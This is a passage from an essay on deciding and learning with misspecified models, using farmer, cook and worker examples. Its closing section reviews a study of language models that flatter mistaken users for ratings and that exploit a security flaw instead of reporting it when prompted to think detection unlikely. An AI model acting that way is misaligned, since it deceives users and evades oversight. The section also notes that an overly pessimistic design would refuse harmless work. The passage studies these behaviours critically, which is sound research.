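Larger trials reduce random error, but they don't correct a model with the wrong form. Suppose a farmer has tried moderate amounts of fertilizer on hundreds of plots and fits a straight line to the yields. The line may be very accurate for those amounts. But if it slopes upwards, the amount with the highest predicted yield is the most the farmer can buy, which is far outside the data and might kill the crop. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a similar theoretical case, in which a model is very accurate on past data but none of the benefit it predicts from the optimized choice is real.

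An agent that suspects something like this, but doesn't know what the error is, can't correct it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed that such an agent should look for acts that would still do fairly well if its model were somewhat wrong. They adapted the idea from control engineering. The value of an act f is

V(f) = minₚ [Σₛ p(s) × u(f(s)) + λR(p‖q)]

Here q is the agent's model and p is any probability distribution over the states. The first term is the expected utility of the act if p is true. R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s) ÷ q(s)). It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. The positive number λ shows how far the agent trusts its model. We can imagine an opponent who chooses p to make the act look as bad as possible but is penalized for departing from q. If λ is very large, the penalty keeps the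 opponent at q, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend this to an agent with several models and derive the rule from axioms:

V(f) = minₚ [Σₛ p(s) × u(f(s)) + min_{q in Q} c(p, q)]

Q is the set of structured models, which are models with a scientific or other substantive reason behind them. A government planning its climate policy, for example, might use a set of existing climate models. The function c(p, q) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. The second term is therefore a penalty for the distance between p and the nearest structured model. Distributions outside Q have no theory behind them, and the agent considers them only to see how much an error would matter. With a single structured model and c = λR, the rule is Hansen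 and Sargent's.

To see how it works, suppose the farmer can sow A or let the field to a neighbour for a rent worth 60. One model gives A a 0.7 chance of a good harvest and another gives it 0.8, so sowing A is worth 70 or 80 and beats the rent on both. But the farmer fears that both models are wrong and uses c = λR with λ = 100. For each model q, the minimum has a simple form:

−λ ln Σₛ q(s) × exp(−u(f(s)) ÷ λ)

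For the first model, this is −100 ln(0.7e⁻¹ + 0.3) = 58.4. The imaginary opponent lowers the chance of a good harvest from 0.7 to about 0.46, which makes A worth 46.2, and the penalty for doing so adds 12.2. For the second model, the result is 70.5. The rule takes the lower of the two, 58.4, which is less than the rent. The farmer therefore rents out the field, although sowing it is the better choice under each model.

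The rule wouldn't have prevented the mistake at the start of this section. A farmer whose only model gives A a 0.7 chance and B a 0.5 chance values A at 58.4 and B at 38.0 under it, and still sows A. The rule allows for the same degree of error about both seeds, but the farmer was wrong only about A. To choose B, the farmer would have to include a model in which A does worse than B.

### Objective and subjective rationality

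Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build their axioms on two notions of rationality from *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010). A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. An objectively rational choice can still rest on a false model, since people can agree on a model that is false.

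Gilboa and colleagues represent the available evidence by a set of probability distributions. One act is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs of acts unranked. If the rent were 75 instead of 60, sowing A would be better on the farmer's second model and worse on the first, so the farmer couldn't convince others that either choice was right.

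But the farmer has to do something with the field. Gilboa and colleagues connect the two notions with two axioms. Consistency requires the person to follow the objective ranking wherever there is one. Caution requires the person to choose a certain outcome over an uncertain act unless the uncertain act is objectively at least as good. Together with their other axioms, these imply the maxmin rule, which judges each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. The farmer would accept a rent of 75, because A's lowest expected utility is 70.

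Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues keep both axioms but replace each model's expected utility with the penalized value. With a rent of 60, the maxmin rule selects sowing A, since 70 is more than 60. With the penalized values of 58.4 and 70.5, neither choice is objectively better, so a cautious agent takes the rent. The maxmin rule therefore suits an agent that doesn't know which of its models is right, but if the agent fears they are all wrong, their 2025 rule is more suitable.

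### Whether such caution is rational

This kind of caution violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you like f at least as much as g, you should also like a gamble between f and a third act h at least as much as the same gamble with g in place of f.

Gilboa and colleagues argue against making independence a requirement of subjective rationality. Suppose you know nothing about a region's climate and can bet on a wet summer or on a dry one for the same prize. You have no reason to prefer either bet. But if a fair coin decides which bet you get, you have an even chance of winning whatever the weather is. You might reasonably prefer the coin flip to either bet, because your chance of winning no longer depends on something you know nothing about. This preference violates independence, but it is hard to see how anyone could convince you it is a mistake.

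Another argument is that expected utility theory has no obvious way to represent the belief that all one's models are wrong. A model's probability is usually the probability that it is correct, so if the farmer thinks neither model is correct, both should get zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading the probability as the agent's confidence that the model is the *best approximation* in the set. This reading allows the models to have positive probabilities, but it doesn't justify choosing as if the approximation were exact.

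A defender of expected utility can reply that the farmer should express the doubt as a probability, for example by lowering A's chance from 0.7 to 0.58. The farmer would then also prefer the rent, without violating any axiom. It may be hard to justify 0.58, but no easier to justify a value for λ. The farmer rents out the field if λ = 110 but sows it if λ = 120.

The violation of independence can also look unreasonable. Suppose that after the harvest the government will toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, confiscate the rent or the crop, leaving the farmer with the equivalent of a bad harvest. The risk halves the value of both a good harvest and the rent, so it seems irrelevant to the choice. But with λ = 100, sowing A is now worth 32.2 by the 2025 rule and the rent is worth 30, so the risk of confiscation makes the farmer sow A instead of letting the field. A weaker form of independence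 that covers only mixtures with certain outcomes would rule out such cases, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent who satisfies it must use the maxmin rule, and so trusts that one of its models is right.

With a single model, the rule may not depart from Savage. The simple form above ranks acts in the same order as expected utility with the utility function −exp(−u ÷ λ), so the farmer chooses between seeds and rents like someone who trusts the model and strongly dislikes risk. The farmer differs from such a person only in gambles with known chances. The farmer values a lottery ticket with a known 0.7 chance of winning 100 at 70, but a seed with the same chance according to the model at only 58.4.

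Many people also find it unreasonable to judge an act only by its worst case, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. One far-fetched model in the set can determine the choice. They mention that one could drop the caution axiom and use a smaller set of distributions, or a single one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues likewise describe a version that averages the penalized values instead of taking the lowest. If the farmer gives the two models equal weight, sowing A is worth 64.4, and the farmer sows it.

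None of these rules guarantees a smaller loss. The farmer who takes the rent of 60 does better by 20 than one who sows A if A's true chance is 0.4, but worse by 10 if it is 0.7. Caution is easiest to defend when a person has good reason to distrust a model but no basis for saying how wrong it is, and when a bad outcome would be much worse than a missed opportunity. Even then, caution seems rationally permissible rather than required, since someone who settles on 0.65 and sows the field hasn't made an obvious mistake either.

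Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the agent commits to a complete plan at the start. They leave aside whether a cautious agent would still want to follow it after seeing some of the results.

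## Acting and learning with a wrong model

A farmer who wrongly expects good harvests from seed A may learn otherwise after sowing it for a few bad summers. But repetition corrects a wrong model only if the agent takes the true hypothesis seriously to begin with, and if its own acts produce evidence that separates this hypothesis from the others. For example, a farmer who sows A every year never finds out how well seed B would grow.

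### What a misspecified learner ends up believing

In the simplest case, the agent's acts don't affect what it observes. The cook who considered only two hypotheses, that one egg in twenty is rotten or that one in ten is, became almost certain of one in ten after seeing thirty rotten eggs in a hundred. Berk (1966) showed more generally, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, that under certain conditions an agent who follows Bayes' rule ends up giving nearly all its probability to the hypotheses in its set that are closest to the truth, even if the truth isn't in the set.

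"Closest" here means having the lowest relative entropy, the quantity that Hansen and Sargent use as a penalty. It measures how much better, on average, the true probabilities predict each observation than the hypothesis does. For the cook, "one in ten" has a relative entropy of 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 0.154, and "one in twenty" has 0.324. The difference is 0.170, so a typical egg multiplies the odds in favour of "one in ten" by e^0.170, or about 1.19. Over a hundred eggs, the odds reach the cook's 24 million to one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar result for much larger sets of hypotheses.

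The hypothesis that predicts best is not always the best one to act on. Suppose that 11 percent of eggs are rotten, and the cook considers only two hypotheses, 13 percent and 1 percent. The cook will settle on 13 percent, which is nearly right, and use the saucer. But at the true rate the bowl is slightly better (8.9 points against 8.78), and a cook who believed the much less accurate figure of 1 percent would have used it.

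Beliefs may also never settle. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give an example that goes back to Berk. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25 percent or 75 percent of the time, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75 percent by three, and each tail divides them by three, so ten more heads than tails make the odds about 59,000 to one. In an endless series of tosses, the lead keeps changing between heads and tails, so the person keeps swinging between near certainty of one false hypothesis and near certainty of the other.

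### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The cook sees the same eggs whether they go into the bowl or the saucer. A farmer's choice of seed, on the other hand, determines which seed he gets evidence about. Esponda and Pouzo (2014, published 2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, adapted Berk's result to cases like the farmer's. For a single agent who keeps repeating one act, their definition works like this:

1. The agent has a set of hypotheses, each of which gives probabilities for the outcomes of every act.
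2. The agent repeats an act x for a long time, so the outcomes it observes follow the true probabilities for x.
3. Among its hypotheses, find those with the lowest relative entropy when we compare their predictions *for x* with these true probabilities. Their predictions for other acts don't count.
4. The agent's belief gives probability only to the hypotheses found in this way.
5. By this belief, x has the highest expected utility.

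If all five conditions hold, x is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent has no reason to change its act, and the outcomes of the act give it no reason to prefer a different hypothesis. When several people interact, each must meet these conditions given what the others do.

The second half of the name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Economists already had a weaker notion, self-confirming equilibrium, in which people are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what would follow from acts that nobody takes. Esponda and Pouzo show that both are special cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium where people's models are correctly specified. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent can be wrong even about the outcomes it observes, as long as none of its other hypotheses fits them better.

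Suppose a farmer assumes that exactly one of two seeds, A and B, suits his soil. He therefore believes that their chances of a good harvest add up to 100 percent. In fact, A succeeds 60 percent of the time and B 80 percent. If he starts with A, he learns that its chance is 60 percent, infers that B's must be 40 percent, and never switches. If he starts with B, he learns that its chance is 80 percent and keeps sowing B. Both outcomes are equilibria, and his first choice determines which one he reaches.

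### Acts that never settle

Now suppose the soil is poor, and A succeeds 40 percent of the time and B 30 percent. The farmer sows A, learns that it succeeds 40 percent of the time, and infers that B must succeed 60 percent of the time. He switches to B, finds that it succeeds only 30 percent of the time, infers that A must succeed 70 percent of the time, and switches back. Neither seed is an equilibrium, because each one produces evidence that makes the other look better. The economist Yaw Nyarko published an early analysis of such cycles in 1991.

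If the farmer uses all his past harvests, not just the recent ones, he will still switch for ever, but the share of years in which he sows A will approach two thirds. At that share the hypothesis that fits best gives both seeds a chance of 0.5, so he is indifferent between them. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies cases like this, in which the acts don't converge but their frequencies can. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) proves that if the agent may randomize between acts, at least one equilibrium exists in a broad class of long-run problems with finitely many situations and acts.

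Esponda and Pouzo later proposed a looser notion, Berk–Nash rationalizability, that also covers the cycles. An act is Berk–Nash rationalizable if it belongs to a set of acts in which each act is best under some belief that fits the evidence from some mixture of acts in the set. Under suitable conditions, every act that a Bayesian learner keeps returning to is rationalizable. Both seeds are rationalizable for the farmer on poor soil.

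### A worker who is never disappointed

A worker who puts in effort x produces 10 + 10x units on average, plus random noise. Each unit is worth 1 to her, and the effort costs her x²/2. She doesn't know how productive she is. She believes her average output is a + bx, where a is what she would produce without trying (her ability) and b is what each unit of effort adds. So she expects a payoff of a + bx − x²/2. This is highest at x = b, where a little more effort would add as much to output as it costs.

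Suppose she believes that a = 35 and b = 5.

| | Effort of 5 | Effort of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output by her belief | 60 | 85 |
| Average payoff by her belief | 47.5 | 35 |
| True average output | 60 | 110 |
| True average payoff | 47.5 | 60 |

She chooses an effort of 5, expects to produce 60 units, and produces 60 on average. Her belief is very wrong about both her ability and her effort, but the two errors cancel out at this level of effort. Nothing she observes counts against the belief, however long she works. In the terms used for single decisions, she has no disappointment and a loss of 12.5 in every round. Doubling her effort would raise her payoff by 12.5, but she believes it would lower her payoff by 12.5.

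Many other beliefs would trap her in the same way. She chooses x = b, so her prediction is right on average whenever a + b² = 10 + 10b, or

a = 10 + 10b − b²

If b = 12, for example, then a = −14. A worker with this belief underestimates her ability and overestimates how much her effort adds, so she works too hard and earns 58. In general the loss is (10 − b)²/2, so a small error in b causes a very small loss. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) uses the same numbers for a company that is trying to find out whether its advertising works.

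### How overconfidence feeds on experience

People could come to hold such a belief through overconfidence. In a 2018 model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, an agent has a fixed, exaggerated opinion of its own ability and learns only about the world. When results fall short of its expectations, it blames the world and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, and the new results seem to confirm that the world is at fault.

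Suppose the worker starts with the correct estimate of b, 10, but is certain that her ability is 31 when it is really 10. She puts in an effort of 10, expects 131 units and gets 110. Since she can't doubt her ability, she concludes that each unit of effort adds only (110 − 31) ÷ 10 = 7.9. She cuts her effort to 7.9, expects about 93 units and gets 89, so she lowers her estimate again, to 7.3. If she uses only her latest result each time, her next estimates are about 7.14 and 7.06, and they keep falling towards 7. At 7 she expects 80 units and gets 80, so she has no reason to change her estimate. If she used all her results, she would approach the same point more slowly.

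Her belief about effort was correct before she had any experience, and it became less accurate with every round. Her earnings fell from 60 a round to 55.5, and she would have kept earning 60 if she had learned nothing. The evidence didn't help her because her model doesn't contain the right conclusion to draw from it.

### Failing to learn with a correct model

Kaji and colleagues prove that an agent in the worker's position generally still fails to learn even if she can doubt her ability as well. This is surprising because her set of hypotheses then contains the truth, and two different levels of effort would be enough to tell ability and effort apart.

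They assume that the average outcome really is a + bx for some a and b, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the agent starts with a normal distribution over a and b that rules nothing out. The agent updates by Bayes' rule and chooses each act on the basis of its current belief. They then need two conditions on how it chooses:

- When the agent is nearly certain of a and b, its act depends smoothly on its belief, so that small revisions lead to small changes in the act, with no sudden jumps.
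- The act responds to revisions that its current act can't test. For example, a worker who moves from a = 35 and b = 5 to a = 30 and b = 6 still predicts 60 units at an effort of 5, but now wants to put in an effort of 6.

The second condition is h_b ≠ h × h_a, where h(a, b) is the act of an agent that is certain of a and b, and h_a and h_b are the rates at which that act changes with a and b. The worker satisfies it because h = b, so h_b is 1 and h_a is 0. Under these conditions, the probability of learning the truth completely is zero. For almost all true values of a and b that meet the conditions, the agent's estimate of b converges to a wrong number with probability one.

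This happens because the worker's adjustments shrink too fast, even though she seems to experiment every time she adjusts her effort. Her estimate of b changes in proportion to the difference between today's effort and her past average. A small difference leads to a small revision, which leads to a small change in effort, from which she learns even less. When she is close to the truth, each round multiplies the difference by a random factor that is 1 on average, and a quantity like this tends to shrink. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one round of each leaves only 0.75 of the difference. She therefore collects only a finite amount of information about b, however long she works.

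Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers for 5,000 periods each. The advertisers all had the same goals, the same correct model and the same initial belief, which was centred on the truth. Purely by chance, 56 percent ended up overestimating what they would sell without advertising, and 44 percent ended up underestimating it.

The error in this theorem is limited in two ways. First, the worker's best estimate stops at a wrong number, but she stays unsure about b forever, whereas the cook with two hypotheses and the worker who can't doubt her ability lose all their doubts. Second, the wrong estimate may be very close to the right one. At b = 9.5, the worker loses only an eighth of a unit per round. Kaji and colleagues prove that large errors can also last if the agent starts with a fairly confident belief near one of the wrong equilibria.

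Their second condition also has exceptions. Suppose the worker only wanted to produce 60 units and so put in an effort of (60 − a) ÷ b. Her effort would be 5 whether she believed a = 35 and b = 5 or a = 30 and b = 6, so she wouldn't change it in response to the revision that her current effort can't test. Kaji and colleagues show that learning can succeed with probability close to one under a rule of this kind. But a central bank that wants low inflation and also dislikes using its policy instrument generally fails to learn what the instrument does, whether it moves cautiously because it is unsure or acts as if its best estimates were exact.

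### Whether patience helps

The worker in these examples looks only at the current round, whereas a patient worker would sometimes try an unusual level of effort to see what happens. The companion paper *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that takes the value of information fully into account and follows the best possible plan. The conclusion is the same for every discount factor below one, meaning any agent that cares even slightly less about the next round than about this one.

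Such an agent does experiment. But once it is fairly confident, a small experiment lowers its immediate payoff only slightly and the agent also learns little from it. The benefit soon becomes too small to justify as much variation as complete learning requires. So under the same regularity conditions, no plan with a positive probability of complete learning is optimal. If nearly all the values that the agent considers possible meet these conditions, it is right not to try to learn the exact truth, and it knows from the start that it never will.

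Only an infinitely patient agent, one that cares only about its long-run average payoff, can both learn completely and get the best results. It can make its experiments so rare that the average payoff it loses to them goes to zero.

Kaji and colleagues also simulated forward-looking agents with a discount factor of 0.6, in a version of the example where a and b are both 1. Agents that started with an estimate of 0.5 for b had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and agents that started at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. These estimates are still far from the true value, but an agent that acts on an estimate of 0.53 earns about 1.39 per period, or 93% of the possible 1.5.

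These results hold for a stable world with one decision maker, a linear relationship and normal noise. Kaji and colleagues point out that outside information, compulsory experiments or competitors' behaviour could change the result. These are common in practice, and a worker, for example, can usually watch a colleague who works harder.

### Language models in a trap

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to large language models. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings, and the models often agree with users who are wrong, a failing known as sycophancy. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat agreement and honesty as opposites, so that if agreeing has a chance θ of a good rating, correcting the user has a chance of 1 − θ.

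The farmer who thinks that exactly one seed suits his soil makes the same assumption, and it has the same effects here. An agent with a correct model would be honest whenever honesty earned good ratings more often than agreement did. With the false assumption, honesty is the only rationalizable act if it earns good ratings more than half the time and agreement earns them less than half the time. If both usually earn good ratings, the agent can get stuck with either, and if both usually fail to, it keeps switching between them.

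Xu and colleagues tested this on language models from six families, all released in 2024 or 2025, including Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. Each model saw a series of users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, and chose each time whether to agree or to correct them. It then received a score of 1 or 0, with probabilities that the researchers had set separately for each choice. The researchers told the models to maximize "user satisfaction" and to look at the record of what had earned it. Each run lasted 50 rounds, but the record showed only the last ten. The researchers didn't retrain the models, so all the learning took place within the prompt.

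The results followed the predicted pattern. The models were almost always honest when only honesty was rewarded, and mostly agreed when only agreement was rewarded. When both were usually rewarded, their behaviour varied a lot from run to run. When neither was usually rewarded, they switched between the two most often.

However, a simpler rule would produce roughly the same pattern. An agent that repeats an answer after it earns a point, and switches after a zero, will switch often when both answers usually fail and rarely when both usually succeed. It doesn't need to believe that agreement and honesty are opposites. Even an agent with a correct model could stick with an answer that works well and never find out that the other works better. Xu and colleagues write that their experiments "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models. The experiments show that these language models often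 fail to find the better answer from ten noisy results, but they don't show that a false assumption about ratings is the reason.

In the second experiment, the models could report a security flaw for a sure 10 points or exploit it for 100 points, with a loss of 100 if they were caught. If p is the chance of being caught, exploiting is worth 100 − 200p on average, so reporting is better when p is above 0.45. The researchers varied p from 0 to 1 and gave the models one of three prompts:

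| Prompt | What it said about the risk | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | It is below 10 percent | Exploited the flaw nearly always, even when p was close to 1 |
| Pessimistic | It is above 90 percent | Reported the flaw nearly always, even when p was 0 |
| Conflicted | Use the observed frequency, but stay between 10 and 60 percent | Exploited less as p rose, but often didn't stop above 0.45 |

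Xu and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends on the agent's prior beliefs and not on the real risk. But the overconfident prompt also told the models that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that followed its instructions would behave as the theory predicts, whatever it had learned in training. The experiment shows that a prompt can make these models ignore evidence, but it gives no reason to think that they have such fixed beliefs without the prompt. The conflicted models may simply have lacked evidence of the risk, because after ten honest rounds in a row the record no longer contained any case of being caught.

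Xu and colleagues also claim that deception depends on the structure of an agent's beliefs rather than on the size of the penalties. This doesn't follow from their theory, because the threshold of 0.45 depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for being caught were 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.08. An agent that could imagine a risk of up to 10 percent would then learn from being caught that it should report the flaw.

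Their main proposal is to build AI systems that can't form the optimistic beliefs that would make harmful acts look worthwhile. In the theory this works because an agent that can't imagine a low risk of being caught never takes the chance, but it requires deliberately giving the agent a misspecified model. The pessimistic models passed up 100 points even when there was no risk. That is good if nobody should ever take the forbidden act. But an agent that couldn't imagine that any risk was low would also refuse harmless things, and no experience could correct it.

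### Ways out

The worker who believes that a = 35 and b = 5 could discover her mistake by trying an effort of 10. She would produce about 110 units instead of the 85 she expects, and if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, she would almost certainly notice the difference. But she must have some doubt to begin with. If she is completely certain that a = 35 and b = 5, updating by Bayes' rule will never change her belief, and she will expect to lose 12.5 units by experimenting. This is a reason to make some experiments compulsory, or to vary one's acts at random now and then, even when no experiment looks worthwhile.

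As long as the worker who is certain that her ability is 31 stays at an effort of 7, she sees no sign that something is wrong. Experiments would let her notice the problem, although they don't help her on their own. At an effort of 10 she would conclude that each unit of effort adds 7.9, and at an effort of 5 that it adds only 5.8, so no single value of b fits both results.

Noticing such things takes more than Bayes' rule, which only compares the agent's hypotheses with one another. The cook can also ask how surprising the eggs would be if the favourite hypothesis were true. If one egg in ten is rotten, the chance of finding thirty or more rotten eggs in a hundred is about one in 40 million. Any sensible check would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis, although by Bayes' rule the cook is more certain of it than ever. Esponda and Pouzo note that agents in the standard theory never ask this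 question, and that economists have only recently begun to study how people choose and change their models.

If an agent finds that its model fits poorly, it can switch to a wider set of hypotheses. The cook might allow any share of rotten eggs from none to all, and would soon estimate it at about three in ten. The worker might treat her ability as unknown, but she would then be in the situation that Kaji and colleagues describe. If she is still fairly confident of her old estimates, she may stay near them, so she needs to change her effort as well as her model.

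Zhu and Han describe a computer method that does some of this automatically. It tries out different hypotheses, drops those that fit badly, and searches more finely among the promising ones. It searches only the family of models that the designer chose, so if that family is bad, it can find only the best model in it. Choosing models by how much they earn isn't completely safe either. He and Libgober showed that an agent can earn more with a false model than with the true one when other people react to the model.

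### Is the trapped agent irrational?

None of these agents makes a mistake by the belief-relative standard. The worker who is certain that a = 35 and b = 5 does what she believes is best, and it would be irrational for her to try an effort of 10. But she falls short of the fact-relative standard in every round, because an effort of 10 would earn her more. The worker whose estimate ends up at 9.5 also falls short of it, but only slightly.

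The evidence-relative standard distinguishes the cases by how well the agent's evidence supports the belief. The cook has seen thirty rotten eggs in a hundred and still believes that one in ten is rotten. That is plainly unreasonable, even though each step in the cook's reasoning followed Bayes' rule, because the cook ruled out every higher figure before looking. The worker who can't doubt her ability makes the same kind of mistake, unless she has very good evidence for it from another source. For the worker who believes that a = 35 and b = 5, years of producing 60 units at an effort of 5 support the conclusion that a + 5b = 60. But a = 10 and b = 10 also satisfy that equation, so her evidence can't justify certainty in her belief.

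The patient agent in the companion paper is much harder to fault. Its model contains the truth, it stays as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and it carries out every experiment that it can expect to be worthwhile. If its initial belief was reasonable, so is its final estimate, even though that estimate is wrong and will stay wrong. The agent also had good reason not to collect more evidence, because doing so is itself an act with benefits and drawbacks, and given everything it had reason to believe, the benefits weren't large enough.
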